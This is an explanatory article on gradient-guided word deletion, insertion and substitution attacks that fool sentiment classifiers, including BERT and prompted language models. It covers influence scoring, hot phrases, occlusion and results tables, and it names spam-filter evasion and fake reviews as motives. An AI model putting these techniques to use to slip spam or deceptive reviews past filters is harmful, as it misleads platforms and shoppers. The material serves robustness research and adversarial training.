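# Gradient-guided deletion, insertion and substitution of words and phrases to fool sentiment classifiers

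## Sentiment classifiers, input gradients and the difficulty of editing text

A sentiment classifier is a computer model that labels the opinion in a piece of writing, usually a review, most often as "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small, well-chosen change to the input can make a neural network err. In a review, the change is to delete, insert or replace words or phrases. Anyone who can compute the network's gradients, the same kind of quantity that engineers use to train it, can work out which words to change and often what to change them to. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes the first such attack on a movie-review classifier.

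### How a review becomes numbers

A classifier with two labels outputs two probabilities that add up to one and assigns the label with the higher probability. Its input must also be numeric, so text must be converted to numbers first.

The simplest remedy is to count words. In an example from the documentation of the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a standard collection of film reviews, the entry "0:7" means that the first word in the vocabulary, "the", appears seven times in the review. Counts discard word order, so "not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" have identical counts. Even so, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, the paper that introduced the collection, labelled about 88% of its test reviews correctly with word counts and a linear model. Single words evidently carry much of the sentiment, which is one reason why changing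 a few of them can lower a classifier's accuracy so much.

A one-hot vector represents one word or one character. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it is a list of 10,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the word's position. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) encoded characters this way in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, using an alphabet of 70 characters, so "c" becomes a one in third place and zeros everywhere else. Every pair of different one-hot vectors is the same distance apart, so the vectors carry no information about which words resemble each other.

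An embedding represents a word as a vector whose values are learned in training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, represented each word by 300 numbers, which an earlier model had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. Words with similar vectors can still express opposite opinions. In those vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences, so an attacker who swaps a word for its nearest neighbour can reverse what a review says. The nearest neighbour of "bad" became "terrible" after Kim trained the vectors further on movie reviews.

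Four kinds of model turn these numbers into a label in the experiments on edited reviews:

- A convolutional network slides filters over short windows of text (three to five words in Kim's version) and keeps the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the review it occurs.
- An LSTM, short for long short-term memory network, processes the words in order and updates a memory at each step.
- BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the words together, so that the vector for each word comes to depend on its neighbours. Its developers trained it on a large body of general text, and users then train it a little further on labelled reviews.
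- A prompted language model is a general text generator of the kind behind today's chatbots. The user writes an instruction asking whether a review is positive or negative, and the model generates the answer.

### The reviews

Researchers test attacks on a handful of public collections.

| Collection | Contents | Size | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews | 50,000 | 215 |
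| MR | Film reviews of one sentence each | 10,662 | 20 |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, neutral ones removed | 9,613 | 19 |
| CR | Customer reviews of cameras, music players and other products | 3,775 | 19 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews from the site Yelp | 598,000 | 152 |

The figures for the three short collections come from Kim, and the average lengths for IMDB and Yelp come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, extends MR and also has a version with 11,855 sentences in five grades, from very negative to very positive.

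Maas and colleagues built the IMDB collection of film reviews. They left out lukewarm reviews, so a negative review scores at most 4 out of 10 and a positive one at least 7. They also took no more than 30 reviews of any film and put different films in the training and test halves, so that a classifier gains nothing by memorising the names of actors or characters. Zhang and colleagues built the Yelp collection, which has 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. One and two stars count as negative. Zhang and colleagues describe the positive class as three and four stars, whereas Jin and colleagues describe it as four and five.

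Text length affects how hard an attack is. Two changed words are a tenth of an average MR sentence and less than a hundredth of an average IMDB review, where a reader is far more likely to miss them. But a long review usually has more words that point to the right label, and the classifiers are also more accurate on the long texts. Jin and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on each collection. Before any attack, the three models correctly labelled 80 to 86% of MR sentences, 90 to 92% of IMDB reviews and 95 to 97% of Yelp reviews.

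### Loss, gradients and access

The loss, J, measures how wrong a classifier is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss small over many labelled reviews. The adjustments are based on the gradient, a list of derivatives that show how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss.

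An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input. The same procedure, backpropagation, also yields the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and these make up the input gradient. In a classifier that uses embeddings of 300 numbers, every word in the review has an input gradient of 300 numbers, one for each coordinate. For a small shift δ in the input x,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ

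where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The right-hand side is a first-order estimate. It treats the network as if it were linear near the input, and it becomes less reliable as the shift grows. A training algorithm moves the parameters so that the loss falls; an attacker moves the input so that it rises, until the wrong label becomes the more probable one.

Computing the input gradient requires white-box access, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines as knowledge of everything about the network, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the probabilities or only the label. The probabilities are much more useful because they show whether an edit has brought the classifier closer to an error.

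An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though a human would still give it the same label as before. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label changes. Many papers instead report the accuracy that remains under attack, which is easy to confuse with the success rate. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attacker edits those 90 and changes the predicted label of 72, the success rate is 80% and the remaining accuracy is 18%.

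### A method for images that fails on text

Gradient attacks began with pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which makes an adversarial image x′ in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, they applied the method to a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

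Such small steps are enough because there are so many of them. Take a linear model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, though each input contributes only 0.00007 on average. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be fooled in the same way, and their results support this. With a larger ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits.

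Adding a perturbation to the input is harder with text than with images. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) points out that any value from 0 to 255 is a valid pixel, whereas an arbitrary vector usually corresponds to no word. The movie-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues, for example, had a dictionary of about 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The fast gradient sign method moves each number up or down by ε, which gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible destinations around each word, but only about 10,000 points in the entire space are words.

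Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, tried the method anyway, on a network that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. It was a character-level network of the kind Zhang and colleagues had designed, so the step altered one-hot character vectors instead of word embeddings. The problem is the same, because a shifted one-hot vector no longer represents a character. One entry began "The Suzuki DR-Z400 is a dual purpose motorcycle manufactured by Suzuki." After the step, the network classified it under companies instead of means of transportation, but the text had turned into "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". The stray letters mostly fill the gaps between words, probably because this type of network encodes a blank as all zeros, so even a slight upward push makes some letter the largest entry. Liang and colleagues then changed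 only the characters with the largest gradients. This left most of the entry legible but still produced conspicuous errors such as "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea".

One possible repair is to let the vectors shift and then replace each with the nearest real word. Zhitao Gong and colleagues did this in 2018, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of attacks on text, includes several variants of the procedure. The output is always made of real words, but they may not form coherent sentences. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls the results "word-salad", because the procedure treats every word as an equally good target and replaces them all. The step size is also hard to choose. If it is small, the nearest word is still the original one and nothing changes. If it is large, the replacement may have little to do with the original, or may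 be its opposite, as with "bad" and "good".

Liang and colleagues stopped adding the gradient to the text and used it only to find the words and phrases that most affect the classifier's output. They then edited the text by ordinary deletion, insertion or replacement. Most later work builds on this approach.

### What an edited review has to achieve

A small ε is enough to keep an image looking the same. Text has no equivalent, since a single word can reverse a review, so researchers have had to define what counts as success. Liang and colleagues require that the edit change the classifier's label, leave the meaning intact so that people still classify the text correctly, and not catch a reader's attention. Jin and colleagues divide the second requirement in two. People should give the edited review the same label as before, and they should also judge that it means the same. The distinction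 matters because replacing praise for the music with praise for the acting keeps a review positive but changes its meaning.

*Breaking BERT* (2025), a study of attacks on sentiment classification of Twitter posts, illustrates two ways an edit can fail. Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" changes the sentiment for human readers as well as for the classifier. A misspelling may preserve the sentiment, but it makes the text less fluent.

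The requirements conflict because the words that most influence the label tend to be the ones that carry the opinion, and those are the words an attacker should most avoid changing. Deleting "terrible" from "a terrible film with a good cast" may well change the label from negative to positive. But the new text really is positive, so the classifier has made no mistake and the edit has not produced an adversarial example. An attack success rate alone does not distinguish such edits from real adversarial examples, so somebody has to read the edited texts. In the view of Jin and colleagues, misspelling, erasing words and inserting phrases all produce unnatural sentences.

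How much each requirement matters depends on who makes the edit. Liang and colleagues give the example of a spammer, whose message has to get past a filter and still deliver its advertisement. A few odd phrases may not matter to the spammer as long as the advertisement survives. A writer of fake reviews might want shoppers to read a complaint about a rival's product while the site's software counts it as praise, and would need the text to look as if an ordinary customer wrote it. Samanta and Mehta describe a slower attack, in which someone feeds misleading texts to a deployed model in the hope that its operators will retune it on them and make it worse on ordinary texts.

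These outsiders rarely have white-box access because, as Xu and colleagues note, companies usually keep their models' parameters private. Most people with white-box access are researchers and developers testing their own models. They want to know whether a classifier responds to the opinion in a review or only to certain words, and they can add the adversarial examples they find, with the correct labels, to the next round of training.

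## Finding the most influential words and phrases

An attacker who wants to change only a few words has to find the ones that most affect the predicted label. The usual method is to give every word in the review an influence score, which estimates how much that word contributes to the label. The attacker then edits words from the highest score down until the label changes.

### Removing one word at a time

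The most direct way to score a word is to take it out and run the classifier again. Samanta and Mehta define the contribution C of a word w to the label y of a review s with two formulas. If the classifier still assigns y without the word,

C(w, y) = p(y | s) − p(y | s without w)

and if the label changes to y′,

C(w, y) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s without w)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a label.

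Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If removing "superb" lowers that probability to 0.70, the word scores the difference, 0.20. If removing "enjoyable" lowers it to 0.40, the label changes to negative, which now has a probability of 0.60. The word then scores the sum of the two winning probabilities, 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50, instead of the difference, 0.50. With two labels, the winning one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a word scores at most 0.5 if the label stays the same and at least 1 if it changes. Words whose removal changes the label therefore always rank above the rest. Scores can also be negative. If removing "slow" raises the positive probability to 0.95, the word scores −0.05, and deleting it would make the classifier harder to fool.

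These scores are exact in that they record what the classifier does without the word. But computing them takes one run of the classifier on the original review and another for each word, or about 21 runs for an average MR sentence and 216 for an average IMDB review. Samanta and Mehta considered this too slow for texts of several paragraphs.

### The gradient shortcut

They replaced the exact score with

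C(w, y) = −∇_w J

which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the word, with its sign reversed. One run of the network gives the loss, and one backward pass then gives the derivatives for all the words together, however long the review is.

Samanta and Mehta argue, by analogy with training, that −∇J indicates how much each word matters to the classifier because it is the adjustment to the input that would reduce the loss. The first-order estimate justifies the formula more precisely. Their classifier takes word counts as input, so each word is one number with one derivative. Removing one occurrence lowers the count by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is −1 × ∇J, which equals C. If the derivative for "superb" is −0.25, removing one "superb" should raise the loss by about 0.25.

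The exact score measures probability and the shortcut measures loss, but for small changes they rank the words in the same order. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p, a small rise of C in the loss lowers the probability by about p × C. Since p is the same for every word in a review, a larger C means a larger drop. In the example, p × C is 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.23, close to the exact score of 0.20.

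A drawback of word counts is that all occurrences of a word share one derivative, so "good" gets the same score in "a good cast" as in "not good". A classifier that uses embeddings has a separate gradient for each occurrence.

### Norm or signed product

Each word's gradient is a vector, and the attacker has to reduce it to one number before sorting the words. According to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), the common solution is to take the vector's length, or norm. This is usually the square root of the sum of the squared components. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add up the absolute values instead.

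BERT splits rarer words into pieces, each with its own gradient, so the pieces' scores have to be combined into one score for the word. Yoo and Qi average them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses gradient rankings to detect edited texts. It adds the scores up, which favours words with many pieces.

The alternative to the norm is the signed product −∇J·e, where e is the word's embedding. If a zero vector replaces a deleted word's embedding, the shift is δ = −e, and the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss is δ·∇J = −∇J·e. Interpretability researchers call this calculation input × gradient, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a local, first-order technique.

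The two scores can disagree about which word matters most. Take a review with embeddings of only two numbers:

| Word | Embedding e | Input gradient ∇J | Norm | Signed product −∇J·e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| film | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, −0.9) | 1.27 | 0 |

For "good", the norm is √(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.85 and the signed product is −(−0.80 + 0.15) = 0.65. For "film", the norm is √(0.81 + 0.81) = 1.27, but the signed product is 0 because its two parts, 0.45 and −0.45, cancel out. An attacker would therefore start with "film" when sorting by norm but with "good" when sorting by signed product.

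The norm measures how fast the loss would change if the word's vector moved in the worst direction. For "film" that direction is (0.9, −0.9), which is at right angles to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding to zero doesn't change the estimated loss. Replacing "film" with another word might still raise the loss a lot, if a real word lies in roughly that direction. So the norm is more useful for choosing which words to replace, while the signed product is more useful for choosing which to delete.

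The norm also discards the sign. If the gradient of "good" were (0.8, −0.3), its norm would still be 0.85, but its signed product would be −0.65, and deleting the word should make the classifier more confident. In a positive review that describes a film as "slow but moving", both adjectives may have large gradients although only "moving" supports the label. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who ignores direction cannot predict the effect of an edit precisely. They still consider the norm a sound rule of thumb, and many attacks use it. (They list Samanta and Mehta's attack among these, although its formula keeps the sign.)

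The signed product also has a weakness, because it approximates deleting a word by replacing its vector with zeros. Actually deleting a word makes the words on either side neighbours, and the classifier may process them together. Zeros instead leave a gap between them, which may itself affect the classifier's output.

### From hot characters to hot phrases

Liang and colleagues wanted whole phrases as well as single words, and one of their two target networks reads characters. They built up from characters to phrases in four steps:

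1. Compute the input gradient for every text in the training set. Each character is a one-hot vector, so it has one derivative for every character in the alphabet.
2. In each text, select the 50 characters with the largest derivatives, regardless of sign. These are the hot characters.
3. Mark every word that contains at least three hot characters as a hot word.
4. Join neighbouring hot words into a hot phrase. A hot word with no hot neighbour counts as a phrase by itself.

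The method for choosing characters resembles ranking by norm and has the same weakness. With an alphabet of 70 characters, 69 of the 70 derivatives at any position belong to characters that are not there. A position can therefore be hot because a different character would change the loss, even if the current one contributes little. The three-character rule probably filters out some of these cases.

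The first steps are unnecessary for the network that reads words. Liang and colleagues looked for the word vectors with the largest gradients and treated the corresponding words as hot.

They then used the hot phrases in two ways. A hot training phrase is one that is often hot in the training texts of a particular class. To find these phrases, Liang and colleagues grouped the hot phrases from the whole training set by label and counted them. For encyclopedia entries about buildings, the most frequent were "historic" (7,279 times), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418) and "located" (2,604). The training set has an average of 40,000 entries per class. "Register" presumably comes from the many American buildings on the National Register of Historic Places, so the network had learned something about the sources of its training texts as well as about buildings. Further down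 are "is a" and "is", which suggests that very common words can reach the list through sheer frequency. ("Is" has only two letters, so the three-character rule must have had exceptions.)

A hot sample phrase is one with high gradients in the text under attack. One example is "seven-part British television series", from an entry about *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* that the network classified under films.

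An attacker uses the hot training phrases to choose what to insert and the hot sample phrases to decide where to edit. To make a negative review look positive, the attacker would take words such as "great" from the hot training phrases of positive reviews, and use the gradients of the negative review to decide where to put them and which existing words to alter. The attacker can compile the training phrases once and reuse them, but must compute the sample phrases for each review. Compiling the training phrases requires the training texts, or at least similar ones.

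### Occlusion

Liang and colleagues also found both kinds of phrase without gradients, by occlusion, which measures a word's influence by hiding or deleting it and running the model again. They replaced each word in turn with as many spaces as it had letters. Extra spaces add almost nothing to the meaning of an English text, and matching the word's length kept the rest of the text in position, which matters to a network that reads characters.

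The *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* entry has 70 words, so occlusion took 70 extra runs. The network was initially 95.5% confident that the entry described a film. Covering "television" lowered this to 53.3%, and covering "British" lowered it to 68.6%. Covering the first "Edward" raised it to 98.2%, so that word had slightly lowered the network's confidence in the label. Unlike a norm, occlusion shows the direction of a word's influence as well as its size.

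Roth and colleagues list attacks that hide the word in other ways. Some delete it, as Jin and colleagues do, while others replace it with an unknown-word token, a mask token or a vector of zeros. Another variant, suited to networks that process a text in order, compares the output for the text before a given word with the output when that word is included.

To find hot training phrases by occlusion, Liang and colleagues took one word from each training text, the one whose covering changed the output most, and counted these words by class. For the CR collection of product reviews, with the network that reads words, "great" headed both positive lists and "not" headed both negative ones. The top ten words of each list, grouped by the method that found them, were:

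| Found by | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | best, easy, excellent, good, great, love, nice | annoying, flaw, little, no, not, problem, problems, slow |
| Gradient only | awesome, not, pleased | too, useless |
| Occlusion only | and, no, well | bit, 't |

The two methods' lists share seven of the ten positive words and eight of the ten negative ones. Any reader would pick out most of the shared words, which suggests that the classifier really does depend on opinion words and that both methods detect this. "Not" appears on the positive gradient list, perhaps because Liang and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient. A "not" in a favourable review may push the classifier towards the negative label and still have a large derivative. The word could also have been part of favourable phrases such as "not too long at all", which occurs in one of their positive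 reviews.

Across all the collections, about 80% of the hot training phrases were the same whether found by gradients or by occlusion, and the hot sample phrases for a single text often matched too. Each method also found words that the other missed and that worked in attacks. Only gradients picked out "disappointed" and "terrible" as negative words in the product reviews, and only occlusion picked out "beautiful" and "charming" as positive words in the MR film reviews.

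Gradients did not save time in these experiments. Finding the hot training phrases for the 14 encyclopedia classes took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours with occlusion on a desktop computer. This is surprising because occlusion needs a separate run for each word, and it suggests that much of the time was spent on something other than running the network. For the small review collections, the whole process took a few minutes.

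### How much a ranking helps an attack

Two rankings can agree even if neither makes an attack more successful. Papers that introduce a new attack often change both the ranking and the permitted edits, so a higher success rate may come from looser limits on edits. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris et al., 2020) held the permitted edits constant and varied only the search method.

The attacks replace words with synonyms. The attacker ranks the words once and works down the list. At each word, the attacker tries every permitted synonym and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, stopping when the label changes or the words run out. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original, and an automatic measure must rate the new text as very similar to the old one. The attacker can change a word only once and cannot change very common words.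 The synonyms come from one of three sources: neighbouring words in a set of embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart; HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning; or WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms.

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, ranking the words by gradient norm, by the effect of deleting each word, or at random. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of classifier runs per successful attack.

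| Ranking | Embedding-based synonyms | HowNet synonyms | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 33.2%, 55 runs | 77.6%, 189 runs | 53.7%, 94 runs |
| Deletion | 33.7%, 189 runs | 91.9%, 364 runs | 54.3%, 238 runs |
| Random | 29.9%, 61 runs | 72.3%, 279 runs | 53.9%, 118 runs |

With embedding-based synonyms, the gradient ranking succeeded almost as often as the deletion ranking and needed less than a third of the runs. The difference of 134 runs is close to the length of an average Yelp review, as expected, since the deletion ranking uses one run per word before the first edit. With HowNet synonyms, the deletion ranking succeeded more often, by 14 percentage points.

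The random order did surprisingly well, and with WordNet synonyms it matched the gradient ranking. The choice of synonyms mattered far more than the choice of ranking, partly because an attacker who may work through the whole review will eventually reach the influential words in any order. But a poor order wastes edits on words that hardly matter, and each of these edits makes the text less similar to the original, so the attacker may reach the similarity limit before the label changes. Consistent with this, in reviews that every search method attacked successfully with embedding-based synonyms, the attacker changed 6.2% of the words with the gradient ranking, 6.9% with the deletion ranking and 8.2% in random order. A good ranking therefore helps reduce the number of edits, which matters if a person will read the review.

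On the one-sentence reviews of MR, the gradient and deletion rankings performed similarly, and neither was consistently better. With embedding-based synonyms, attacks on BERT succeeded on 19.8% of sentences using the gradient ranking and 17.0% using the deletion ranking; with WordNet, the figures were 53.4% and 54.0%. The gradient ranking still needed fewer runs, for example 14 against 29, but the difference was smaller because short reviews have fewer words to delete. Against an LSTM on Yelp with embedding-based synonyms, the success rates were 49.3% for gradients, 49.1% for deletion and 47.4% for random order.

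Yoo and colleagues also tested a task outside sentiment, in which BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. With HowNet synonyms, attacks succeeded on 68.4% of these texts when they ranked words by gradient and on 82.6% when they took words in random order, so ranking by gradient can be worse than not ranking at all. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model, collection and synonym source, ranking words by the effect of hiding or deleting them, known as occlusion, worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient. They recommend occlusion as a substitute when an attacker has no access to gradients.

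The number of runs is only a rough guide to the time an attack takes, since the attacker also has to find synonyms and compare texts. Yoo and Qi measured the time because they wanted to produce adversarial examples fast enough to train on. The attack of Jin and colleagues, which ranks words by deletion, took 17,268 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT as the target, or about 17 seconds per review. When Yoo and Qi changed only the ranking, from deletion to gradients, the time fell to 8,760 seconds, or about 9 per review. Ranking by gradients needs about 200 fewer runs per review, so most of the remaining time must go on choosing and checking the synonyms. Their own attack took only 5,988 seconds, partly because it used a smaller program to compare the texts.

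### Where the linear estimate fails

Roth and colleagues write that gradient scores assume that the loss is nearly linear around the input and that the other words stay unchanged. They think both assumptions probably fail in most cases, but attacks based on them usually succeed.

The first assumption is doubtful because edits to text are far larger than the pixel changes that fool an image classifier. Deleting a word sets every number in its embedding to zero, and a gradient computed at the starting point may not stay accurate over so large a change. The size of the error depends on the network. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measured this error in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shrank the model's internal vector for one word, or piece of a word, at one layer and compared the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer with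 the first-order estimate. Among the vectors with the largest effects, the median fall was within about 10% of the estimate. This is encouraging for gradient scores, but individual errors could still be large, and the texts were eight worked solutions to mathematics problems, not reviews.

Saturation causes a different error. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the loss is close to zero and the loss curve is almost flat. With two labels, the loss is J = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the log-odds of the correct label. At z = 6, the correct label has a probability of 99.75%, and the loss is 0.0025 and changes by only about 0.0025 per unit of z. If deleting a phrase lowers z by 8, to −2, the label changes and the loss rises by 2.12, about a hundred times the linear estimate of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

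This kind of saturation does little harm to a ranking, because it scales the gradient of every word in the review by the same small factor. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that a function can have a gradient near zero and still change considerably when its input moves far enough. If a hidden unit is in a flat region like this, almost no gradient passes through it to the words that feed it, whereas words that act through other units keep theirs, so an influential word can end up near the bottom of the list.

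Words also interact, which violates the second assumption. Suppose that one filter of a convolutional network passes on only its strongest response, and that it responds with 2.0 to "excellent" and with 1.9 to "superb" in the same review. All of the filter's gradient goes to "excellent" and none to "superb", and the linear estimate is that deleting "excellent" would lower the filter's output by 2.0. The output actually falls by only 0.1, because the response to "superb" is then the strongest. An attacker would have to delete both words to remove the output. Occlusion measures each single deletion correctly, but if it covers only one word at a time, it also misses the effect of deleting both.

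A more accurate formula adds a second-order term to the estimate:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes. When an attacker deletes words a and b together, the new term includes a part that depends on both embeddings, while the first-order estimate only adds their separate scores. Pramanik and colleagues build an influence score from this curvature, the change in the output when they mask each word, and the flow of information through the network. They designed it for models that generate text. It also needs separate calculations for each word, so an attacker who used it would lose the gradient's main advantage.

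Some remedies need less computation. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on translation systems that uses the gradient to shortlist edits, then runs the model on each one to find the best. An attacker can also rank again after every edit, so that the scores reflect the words already changed. Yoo and colleagues tested an exact version of this idea, which tries every synonym for every word before each edit. Against BERT on Yelp, with embedding-based synonyms, it raised the success rate from 33.2% to 39.5% and cut the share of words changed from 6.2% to 3.4%, but it increased the number of model runs per successful attack from 55 to 810. Recomputing the gradient would add only one backward pass per edit.

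### Gradient rankings in recent language models

Most of these attacks targeted BERT or older networks. Gradients have done less well in recent tests on larger language models, especially on short reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested gradient rankings on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that ranked highest, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the ranking beat, so a ranking no better than chance scores about 50%.

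On the short sentences of SST-2, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 had win rates of 56% and 55%, while Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and LFM2 had rates between 42% and 46%, below chance. Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", it scored "a" and "movie" above the adjectives. Rankings based on attention, the weights with which these models combine information from different words, did better on SST-2. Results on full-length IMDB reviews ranged from 43% for GPT-2 to 91% for Qwen 2.5, with Llama 3.2 at 69%.

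They also tested BERT, which allows a closer comparison with the attacks. The gradient ranking beat random selections by a statistically significant margin for 57% of 500 IMDB reviews, more than any of the three other methods they tried, but for none of 500 SST-2 sentences. One reason may be that a fifth of a 19-word sentence is only about four words, which leaves little room for one selection to stand out from another.

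Their test measures whether the top-ranked words are enough to preserve a prediction, but an attacker needs to know whether changing those words will change the prediction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured both, using Llama 3.1 and Mistral on IMDB and SST-2. They set word vectors to zero at random, with probabilities that depended on the words' scores, and adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. When they tended to keep the high-scoring words, gradient scores preserved the output better than random scores for both models on both datasets. When they tended to remove those words, gradient scores changed the output less than random scores in three of the four cases. In the fourth, one of the models on IMDB, gradient scores changed the output more, with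 0.49 on their scale compared with 0.42 for random scores.

Huang and Chan also compared the plain gradient with input × gradient. Multiplying by the embedding gave slightly better results in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than about 0.01. Their method requires scores between 0 and 1, so it cannot represent negative influence or show how much an attacker gains from knowing the sign.

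## Deleting words

Deletion is the simplest edit and the most restricted. An attacker who can only delete has to find words that affect the classifier's prediction but not the reader's understanding, and most reviews contain few of them.

### What deletion does to the input

In a classifier that counts words, deleting "really" lowers that word's count by 1 and changes no other count. If the model is also linear, its score changes by exactly that word's weight, wherever the word appeared in the review.

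Deleting a word from a convolutional network's input removes every window that contained the word and creates new windows across the gap. If the filters span three words, deleting "really" from "it is not really good fun at all" replaces the windows "is not really", "not really good" and "really good fun" with "is not good" and "not good fun". Many filters' outputs may stay the same, because the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, which changes only if it came from a lost window or if a new window produces a stronger one.

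An LSTM processes the words in order, so deleting a word leaves its memory unchanged up to that point but can change it at every later step. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text from end to beginning, so the deletion can affect how it represents earlier words too.

Some "deletion" experiments blank out a word rather than remove it. For example, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) sets the word's embedding to zero. This is convenient for measuring influence, but it can't be done by editing the text of a review.

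### Why deletion alone rarely works

A 19-word sentence allows only 19 single-word deletions, compared with 950 single-word replacements if each word has 50 candidates, and 200,000 single-word insertions if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. Deletion also can only weaken the evidence for the right label, not add evidence for the wrong one, so it succeeds only if the rest of the review leads the classifier to the wrong label.

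Opinion words provide most of the evidence for the right label. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained three networks on the five-grade version of SST and erased words from the test sentences. They scored each word by the relative rise in the loss when it was erased, averaged over the sentences containing it. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, but the reported scores fit this reading.) For example, a word would score 104 if erasing it raised the loss from 0.02 to 2.1, which lowers the probability of the correct grade from 98% to 12%.

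In the bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" scored highest, followed by "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). In an ordinary LSTM, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" both scored 32. In a simpler recurrent network without the LSTM's gates, the top word was "pathetic", at 8.3. The more accurate networks depended more on such words. An attacker who deletes the highest-scoring words will also remove the opinion they express.

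Some scores were negative, meaning the classifier did better without the word. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive sentence, cut the loss by 83%. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" cut it by 82%. An attacker who ranks words by gradient norm may waste edits on such words, because the norm has no sign.

Results for BERT are similar. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, deleted each word in turn from SST sentences, and accuracy fell by an average of only 3.5 points, from 87.8%. This average includes deletions of words such as "the", whereas an attacker would choose more influential words. In another experiment, they removed the most influential 10% of words from every SST-2 text and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 74.6%, compared with 89.2% after random deletions.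 The new classifiers had learned from texts with missing words, so most of the loss probably occurred because the deleted words carried the sentiment.

### Deleting only adverbs

Samanta and Mehta try to protect the meaning with a rule based on grammar. Their program goes through the words from the highest influence score to the lowest. If a word is an adverb with a "considerably high" score, the program deletes it; otherwise it tries another kind of edit. Samanta and Mehta don't give a threshold. They reason that adverbs add emphasis and that a sentence often stays grammatical without them.

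This is true of some adverbs and badly wrong for others, as four constructed reviews show:

| Review | After the deletion | Effect for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is very slow. | The plot is slow. | Still negative, a little milder |
| The jokes are barely funny. | The jokes are funny. | Negative becomes positive |
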